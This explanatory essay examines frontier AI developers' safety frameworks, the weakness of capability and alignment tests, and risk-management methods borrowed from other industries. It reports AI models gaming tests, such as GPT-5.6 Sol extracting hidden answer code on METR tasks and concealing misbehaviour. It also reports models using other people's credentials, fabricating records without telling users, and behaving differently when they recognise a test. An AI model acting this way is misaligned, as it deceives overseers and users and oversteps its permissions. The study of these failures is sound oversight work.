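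On those figures, Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the line, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But the averages for the internet group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. Taking the averages at opposite ends of their margins gives factors from about 1.3 to 6.3, a crude range that still shows how little can be concluded from such small groups. The trial also could not have shown that Opus 4 was over the upper limit, because the comparison group scored 25%. Even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement, and if "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, it couldn't have exceeded 0.75.

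The other evidence was more worrying. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, though it still made mistakes that would have caused many attackers to fail. On two sets of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first set, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the second by a similar measure. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

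Anthropic weighed all the results together when deciding which models needed ASL-3 safeguards, and applied them only to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, which also put it in the range that Anthropic had said required further evaluation. On a separate virology quiz with images, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 all beat the threshold, which Anthropic had set at the experts' average of 22.1%. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need the safeguards. That may well be right, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the thresholds.

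One team at Anthropic wrote up the results, using the best score any version of the model achieved during training, and a second team criticised the report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then made the decision. They had ruled out ASL-4 but could not rule out ASL-3. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that ASL-2 might still be enough for the model.

Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 precautionary, but its announcement also said that the policy requires the higher standard for any model the company has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. On that reading, once the tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 or delay the release.

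For users, the main change was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block those that would help with biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at "universal jailbreaks", prompting techniques that reliably get past a model's restrictions, because an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period. Slower monitoring systems looked for attacks that the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic paid outsiders to report new jailbreaks. Their reports and other tests had already revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company found remedies. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could obtain exemptions.

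Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. Staff who needed access to the weights had to get a second person's approval, and company computers ran only approved software. A less common measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company a better chance of noticing. Anthropic admitted that its limits were preliminary and not yet low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

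These safeguards were narrower than those Anthropic had described in 2023, when it said that states should be unable to steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense. The 2025 standard did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or sophisticated insiders. It also no longer suggested how many hours the expert red team should spend, and it set no pass mark. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Still, Anthropic's rules led it to change how it ran its best model after an inconclusive test result. OpenAI had no such rules two years earlier, when it released GPT-4 after an inconclusive autonomy test.

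### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks through security, deployment safeguards and accountability. Only three developers had such frameworks before a large part of the industry agreed to adopt them in Seoul.

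METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore still had no published framework more than a year and a half after the summit.

METR looked for nine elements in each company's policy. All twelve companies described deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a way to update the policy, and eleven described security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine said when or how often they would test. Nine gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities in tests.

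The frameworks also cover different dangers. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while Cohere's covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic rely heavily on test scores, while Microsoft prefers written descriptions because they are more flexible.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, both proposed the frameworks and compared them. Its counts are easy to check because it quotes the relevant passages, but they record only whether an element is present, so a vague condition for halting counts as much as a precise one. Other researchers have since graded the frameworks on quality.

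### Decisions left to the developers

Because the thresholds are public, a developer can't easily invent a limit after seeing the result, but it can still change an existing one. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed amendments only if the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies, and the company published them before acting on them. The 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are organised around published risk reports.

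The developers also kept the final decision on releases. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI said it would bring in outside testers if it thought a release warranted deeper testing and suitable testers were available.

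Much depends on how these people interpret a few phrases. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model, and Google DeepMind must reduce it to an "acceptable level". Neither company attached a probability to these phrases, whereas American aviation has one for catastrophic failures. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". A reasonable defence of omitting probabilities is that nobody can yet estimate them well and a made-up number would be worse. But without them, two careful people could read the same framework and test results and disagree about whether to release the model.

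Developers differ on whether competitors' weaker safeguards can justify relaxing their own. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline level of risk, because otherwise each company could use the others' carelessness as an excuse. It allowed itself to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 framework is more permissive. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind goes further and treats the availability of similar, poorly protected models as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security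 than it recommends if its measures match what others apply to similar models.

Each of these clauses makes some sense for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. If every company relies on them, though, the least careful developer influences the safeguards of all the others. Google DeepMind says that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum just before the release of Opus 4 in May 2025, pointed out that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI and that the companies' plans remained voluntary.

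## Why test results proved weak evidence of safety

Even a developer that kept every promise in its framework would depend on its tests to know which safeguards a model needed. In October 2023, a few weeks after publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warned that many existing sets of tests were limited indicators of a model's abilities or safety. Over the next three years, developers and outside testers learned more about why. Most of the problems involve reassuring results. A model that breaks into a practice server during a test is clearly able to break into that server, but a model that doesn't may have failed for several reasons, only some of which are reassuring.

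### What a failed attempt leaves open

The imaginary hacking model solved 40% of its tasks, but that figure depends on how many attempts the evaluator allowed. If the model has a 5% chance of solving any given task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k. The same model would therefore score about 5% with one attempt per task, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. A criminal who can tell when an attack has worked, and can keep trying, should expect a success rate near 92%.

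Better prompts, better software and further training can also raise a model's score. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". Because more elicitation might always raise the score further, a test result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Testers also have less time than users. In September 2026, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before the model's release, ran five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary. Once a model is public, far more people can spend months looking for prompts and tools that the testers missed.

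One response is to give testers better access. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software. METR's predecessor had considerably less access to GPT-4. Another response is to add a safety margin, such as the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy. But a margin works only if it is larger than the improvement that later elicitation brings, and nobody knows beforehand how large that will be. A developer that tested the hacking model with single attempts and doubled the result as a margin would have assumed a success rate of 10%.

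### Three hundred clean trials

Other tests check for bad behaviour instead of ability, such as whether a model attacks a system that nobody told it to attack. If a model gets 300 opportunities to do this in testing and never does, an evaluator can calculate how much that proves.

Let p be the chance of a failure on each trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator wants the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty, the usual standard for 95% confidence:

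(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. With 300 trials the exact answer is 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%.

A model that misbehaves once in every hundred uses could pass 300 trials by luck. Over a million uses, it would misbehave about 10,000 times. A model that passes may have a failure rate that is far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

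Even this upper limit is usually too low, because test trials are seldom independent. Evaluators often write a few scenarios and reword them. If the 300 trials are 30 versions of each of ten scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the evaluator effectively has ten trials. The upper limit is then 26%.

The trials must also resemble the situations the model will face after release. Attackers look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, then repeat and share the successful ones. DeepMind's automated red teaming in 2022 had already shown how much the choice of questions matters. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

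In response, OpenAI combines several kinds of evidence. It keeps fixed tests for known failures, monitors models during training and internal use, and tests them with "auditor agents", AI systems that use a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents change the task and adapt to the model's responses. This search finds rare failures much faster than random trials would. It has found models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

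The 3/n rule doesn't apply when auditors find nothing, though, because they chose their trials deliberately. The value of a clean audit depends on how likely the audit was to catch a problem that existed. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, makes this point about tests for misaligned aims in general. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden harmful tendency, and its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch such a tendency 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would catch the tendency only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. Developers could estimate the detection rate by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the auditors find, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

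### When a model outgrows the test

A test can also become too easy. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. By May 2026, the best models were close to the top of that range, and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

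The following month, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a further difficulty. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

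| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | — |

When a model steals the answer, the attempt doesn't show whether it can do the task. Discarding such attempts seems fairer than counting them as successes or failures, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

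METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, and so did not believe the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. The conclusion is reasonable, but a trend is a poor substitute for a test, because testers most need to catch a model that departs from the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR said that it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

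Anthropic had a similar problem. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The opinions of people who use a model every day may well be better evidence than a test that can no longer measure improvement. But the sample was small, and the respondents were judging their own employer's model.

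The natural response is to write harder tests, and METR did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. One of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

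Models still have plenty of room to improve on a test like that, but it is expensive to run because experts have to read and grade each research design, whereas a computer can check whether code runs. Long tasks are also expensive to test. To find out how long people need for a 300-hour task, METR would have to pay each of them for nearly two months of full-time work.

### Models that recognise a test

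Harder tests don't help much if models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that a model's references to being tested became several times more frequent over one experimental training run.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looks for this with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. An AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an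 earlier model.

The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers know that the audit results are less trustworthy than they look, but not how much to discount them.

Safety tests can overstate a danger as well as understate it. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although most people would guess that models behave better when they think someone is watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap is related to what the model believes the test is measuring. For example, a model that thinks an exercise is testing its hacking skill might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

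To make tests harder to recognise, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. Another AI model simulates the responses of any software the new model tries to use. This removes many artificial cues, but an inconsistency in the simulated responses can still reveal the test, and later models may recognise an environment that earlier ones did not. A different approach is to train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published guidelines. If that worked, it would matter much less whether models recognised tests, but developers would still need situations that the model did not recognise as tests to check that it had worked.

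Evaluation awareness also makes improved behaviour hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly obvious, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection. To tell good behaviour from successful concealment, outside testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems, which they don't normally get before a release.

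### From scores to harm

A high score may also be weak evidence about harm in the world, even if the test is hard and the model takes it at face value. The best evidence for this comes from biology, where language models had done very well on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

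On the main measure, four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. On the single task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

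Anthropic's 2025 trial with written plans had found a larger benefit from Claude Opus 4, which was also one of the models available in the laboratory trial. The two trials differed in too many ways to compare directly, but models seem to help people more with planning such work than with doing it.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Written tests use questions phrased by experts, while beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models less effectively than skilled users would. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

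The trial used models from mid-2025 and left out the problem of obtaining materials, and its results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also finds that existing tests reveal only a limited amount about biological risk and that physical trials are probably necessary. Yet it thinks Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards, because the danger is still plausible given the test results. A developer can reasonably act on weak evidence when the possible harm is severe.

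There is a similar gap in AI research. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol implies that the model could complete about half of software tasks that take people 11 hours. Several months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents had a success rate of 46% on its own research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% on those that take four to eight. The tasks aren't the same, but METR's figure would have been a poor guide to how much of OpenAI's research work AI could do.

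### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* addressed this problem for tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do. Anthropic wrote that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The paper mainly recommends choosing a measure that captures the behaviour in question, a property known as construct validity.

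A high refusal rate can be weak evidence of safety. Ryan explains in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail to direct anyone to help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

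Anthropic also advises testing whole conversations, because a person can work towards a harmful request gradually. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* cites Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless by itself. In Anthropic's own tests, a conversation fails if any reply is inappropriate.

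AI models often grade test answers, and Anthropic wants developers to check these grades against human experts' grades. An AI judge may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning, or may favour longer answers. In a separate benchmark that Anthropic introduced in August 2026, a model judging safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

These recommendations are sensible and mostly familiar to anyone who designs psychological tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examined the validity of language-model benchmarks, had already advised developers to define what they want to measure and justify the claim that a test measures it. But better tests of behaviour can conflict with other aims, such as testing safely. After incidents during its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access.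 That makes testing safer but leaves fewer tests that resemble a model's ordinary use.

Even a well-designed test needs a set limit for judging its results. When teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on biological problems, graders estimated that reproducing their work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold, but asks what higher number would have shown that it had.

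### What tests still show

A model's success on a test is still strong evidence of ability, provided the model didn't cheat or learn the answers from its training data. Tests are also useful for finding particular faults and for checking whether a fixed fault returns in a later model.

Tests can also rank models fairly well. In OpenAI's study of warnings, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test's rates were wrong. Trends are also more reliable than single measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or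 too low by a factor of 2.3. The trend might also be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't test.

Rule-out tests, such as those Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, were most reassuring when models were weak enough to fail them. Such evidence was often available in 2023 but has become scarcer, so developers now have to argue from more ambiguous results. That makes it important to say exactly what a test was for. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading an AI evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. METR made this easy in its report on Opus 5.5 by naming the two claims about faster AI research it was trying to assess, and by stating that it did not check whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds or had any particular alignment properties.

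*Declare and Justify* (2024) goes further and argues that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests in any safety plan or regulatory process. For the hacking model, those would include the assumptions that criminals won't find much better prompts than the evaluator did and that the practice servers resemble real firms' computers, neither of which the 40% result can establish.

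## Risk management methods brought in from other industries

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation also have to judge dangers they can't test directly, such as a reactor meltdown. They have spent decades developing ways to estimate such risks and decide who may accept them. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries and analysed which would best suit companies developing advanced AI. Other researchers have since combined such techniques into full procedures for AI developers and graded the companies' frameworks against them. The grades are low, and people disagree about how much the field's newness excuses this.

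### Standards for systems with a known use

Three general documents on managing AI risks came out in 2023, the same year Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk in broadly the same stages as ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies and responsibilities an organisation should have for its AI.

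Ziosi and colleagues find that existing AI standards, including the two from ISO and the IEC, mainly address narrow AI and were largely drafted before general-purpose models emerged. A program that sorts job applications has one purpose and a fairly predictable set of users, so its developer can list what might go wrong. NIST's framework likewise starts from a system's purpose, the people it affects and where it will operate, and offers separate profiles for sectors such as finance and healthcare.

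A frontier model has no fixed use. Its capabilities depend on the prompt, its tools and the software it connects to, so a list of intended uses reveals little about what a criminal could do with it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations don't systematically list possible misuses of their systems. Some researchers tried to address this early. In 2023, for example, Barrett and colleagues adapted NIST's framework to language models.

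In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe that AI companies' frameworks generally neither build on the risk management literature nor cite it. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and they propose a procedure based on that literature.

### From a tolerance to a required safeguard

The procedure depends on a risk tolerance that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would eventually like developers to express it as probability times severity over a period of time, such as dollars of expected damage per year. If nobody can quantify the severity, they would accept a probability for a specific scenario. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only illustrative, and a government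 would probably not accept that risk, which amounts to about one attack a decade.

Multiplying probability by severity gives a 1% chance of losing $500 million the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5 million, but most people would worry more about the first. Stating a risk tolerance as a separate amount and probability keeps the two cases distinct.

A risk tolerance is the amount of harm a developer would accept, which a capability threshold doesn't specify. A developer that picks its safeguards without stating a tolerance has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can't tell what it is. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. They want AI developers to set it openly until regulators do, to consult the public, and to justify any large departure from what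 other industries accept.

Since nobody can observe expected damage directly, the developer next translates its risk tolerance into two kinds of measurable indicator. A key risk indicator, usually a test score, is a proxy for the size of the danger. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. One example is the number of conversations per month in which users get past a model's restrictions. The developer pairs the two, so that when the risk indicator reaches a given value, the control indicator must reach a matching one. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a specified level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't provide that security, it stops development until it can.

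Company frameworks already pair capabilities with safeguards. This approach adds a tolerance that connects them. For any tolerance and any value of the risk indicator, the control indicator must reach a minimum value, so setting two of the three determines the third.

### The hacking model again

The imaginary hacking model can show how this works. In the earlier sum, it raised yearly ransomware losses from $2 million to $4.8 million (200 groups × 8 attempts × 0.03 × $100,000), while its developer would accept an increase of only $1 million. If account checks keep a share *s* of the groups off the model, the added loss falls from $2.8 million to $2.8 million × (1 − *s*). To stay within the tolerance, the developer needs

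2.8 × (1 − *s*) ≤ 1, so *s* ≥ 1 − 1/2.8 ≈ 0.64.

The control indicator is the share of groups that the checks keep out, and its minimum is 64%. The test score enters through the chance of success. Suppose a panel of experts judges that a model scoring 40% on the hacking tasks would let criminals succeed in 3% of their attempts, and that one scoring 60% would let them succeed in 4%. The required safeguard then rises with the score:

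| Criminals' success rate with the model | Added yearly loss without safeguards | Share of groups the checks must keep out |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.2 million | 17% |
| 3% | $2.8 million | 64% |
| 4% | $4.4 million | 77% |
| 6% | $7.6 million | 87% |

The developer can also work backwards from its checks to a limit on the model's success rate. If the best checks it can build keep out 70% of the groups, that limit is about 3.3%, which rules out the model that scores 60%. Campos and colleagues think frontier AI developers are usually in this position because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, which leaves them to control risk mainly by limiting what their models can do.

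The table also shows that the answer depends heavily on the success rate. If the experts can only narrow that rate to between 2% and 6%, the checks must keep out between 17% and 87% of the groups. A developer whose checks keep out 75% would add $300,000 a year if the rate is 2% and $1.9 million, nearly twice its limit, if the rate is 6%. It could design its checks for the 6% rate or pay for an uplift study to narrow the range. Ziosi and colleagues' warning about false precision applies much less to someone who publishes the whole table than to someone who publishes only the 64% figure.

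The share of criminal groups that the checks must keep out can change even if the model doesn't. If the number of groups doubled to 400, that share would rise from 64% to 82%. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to also track outside indicators, such as how much criminals are using language models.

To link scores to success rates, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For instance, the experts might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Results on tasks chosen this way would be more informative than an ordinary benchmark score. But experts can agree and still be wrong, particularly about attacks that have rarely or never happened. Campos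 and colleagues concede that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm in the real world, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below a given tolerance.

Some control indicators don't exist. Once a model can cause serious harm by itself, the developer needs evidence that it won't, in addition to keeping thieves and criminals away from it. Campos and colleagues call the methods for producing such evidence assurance processes, and in early 2025 they found none that gave strong guarantees for large language models. Taken literally, their rule would halt development of any model dangerous enough to require an assurance process. They also say, more leniently, that developers should have credible plans for creating these processes and should state the assumptions behind the plans.

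### Following accidents forwards and backwards

The ransomware calculation treats an attack as a single step with one probability of success. Nuclear and aviation engineers break accidents down much further, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward through what might happen next, with a probability at each branch. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could have caused it.

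For the hacking model, an event tree might start with a criminal applying for an account. Suppose 25% of criminals get past the identity check, and a classifier then misses 20% of their harmful requests. If the two safeguards fail independently, 5% of criminals' harmful requests get through. Now suppose the company exempts vetted security researchers from the classifier, and every criminal who passes the identity check does so by posing as one. The classifier then stops none of their requests, so 25% get through. A fault tree would help reveal the problem, because the false identity would appear as a cause of both failures.

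Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors follow a workbook, first sampling the range of possible hazards systematically so that they rely less on the dangers that first come to mind. They then trace causal chains in both directions to estimate the risks. The method also includes tools for handling uncertainty and recording the assessors' reasoning. This record may be as useful as the estimate, since a later assessor can see which judgements the estimate was based on and change them.

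A tree includes only the events that its makers put in it. Campos and colleagues try to compensate with open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new kinds of risk instead of checking a list. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might assume that a model can help with a biological weapon only by using knowledge from its training, then discover that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The developer would then have to revise its risk model and perhaps its thresholds.

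Most of the remaining work can happen before the final training run, when there is still time to build safeguards and less commercial pressure to skip them. Campos and colleagues also propose that the company name a senior manager as the owner of each risk. A separate chief risk officer would challenge those managers but not make the risk decisions, and internal auditors would report to a committee of the board. Banks and listed companies have long had such roles.

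### How the companies' frameworks scored

SaferAI's researchers turned this procedure into a marking scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% if it dealt with it moderately well, and 100% only if its treatment was exemplary. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

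Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI came closer than most by putting numbers on severe harm, but it didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk.

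METR had earlier found that eight companies gave conditions for halting development. But Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to halt when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less, largely because the companies left themselves so much discretion.

Some commitments became vaguer between versions. Google DeepMind first defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, then replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its policy. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that unless it publishes those reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it is learning or backsliding.

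A hypothetical framework combining the best provision that any company had written for each criterion scored 54%, three times the median. It scored 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but none had a good method of risk analysis to copy.

These percentages measure what companies' published documents say, so a company could score well by promising an audit and then hiring a poor auditor, or score badly because it keeps good practices private. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share test results. Stelling and colleagues didn't grade a nuclear operator or an airline on the same criteria, so the scores don't show how AI companies compare with other industries, and they describe their standard as aspirational. SaferAI devised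 the standard, did the grading and helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides another set of grades, based partly on SaferAI's work. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covered nine companies in its summer edition, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas of safety, including their frameworks, though not every expert graded every area. For the frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

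Five companies received both kinds of grade. The percentages below are SaferAI's, and the letters are the panel's grades for frameworks:

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance | Panel's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% | C− |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% | D |
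| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% | — |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 39% | 75% | — |

The two assessments rank the companies in a fairly similar order, but some companies revised their frameworks between the two, so the scores in a row don't always refer to the same version of a framework. The Future of Life Institute also graded four companies that had published no framework. DeepSeek and Mistral failed, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

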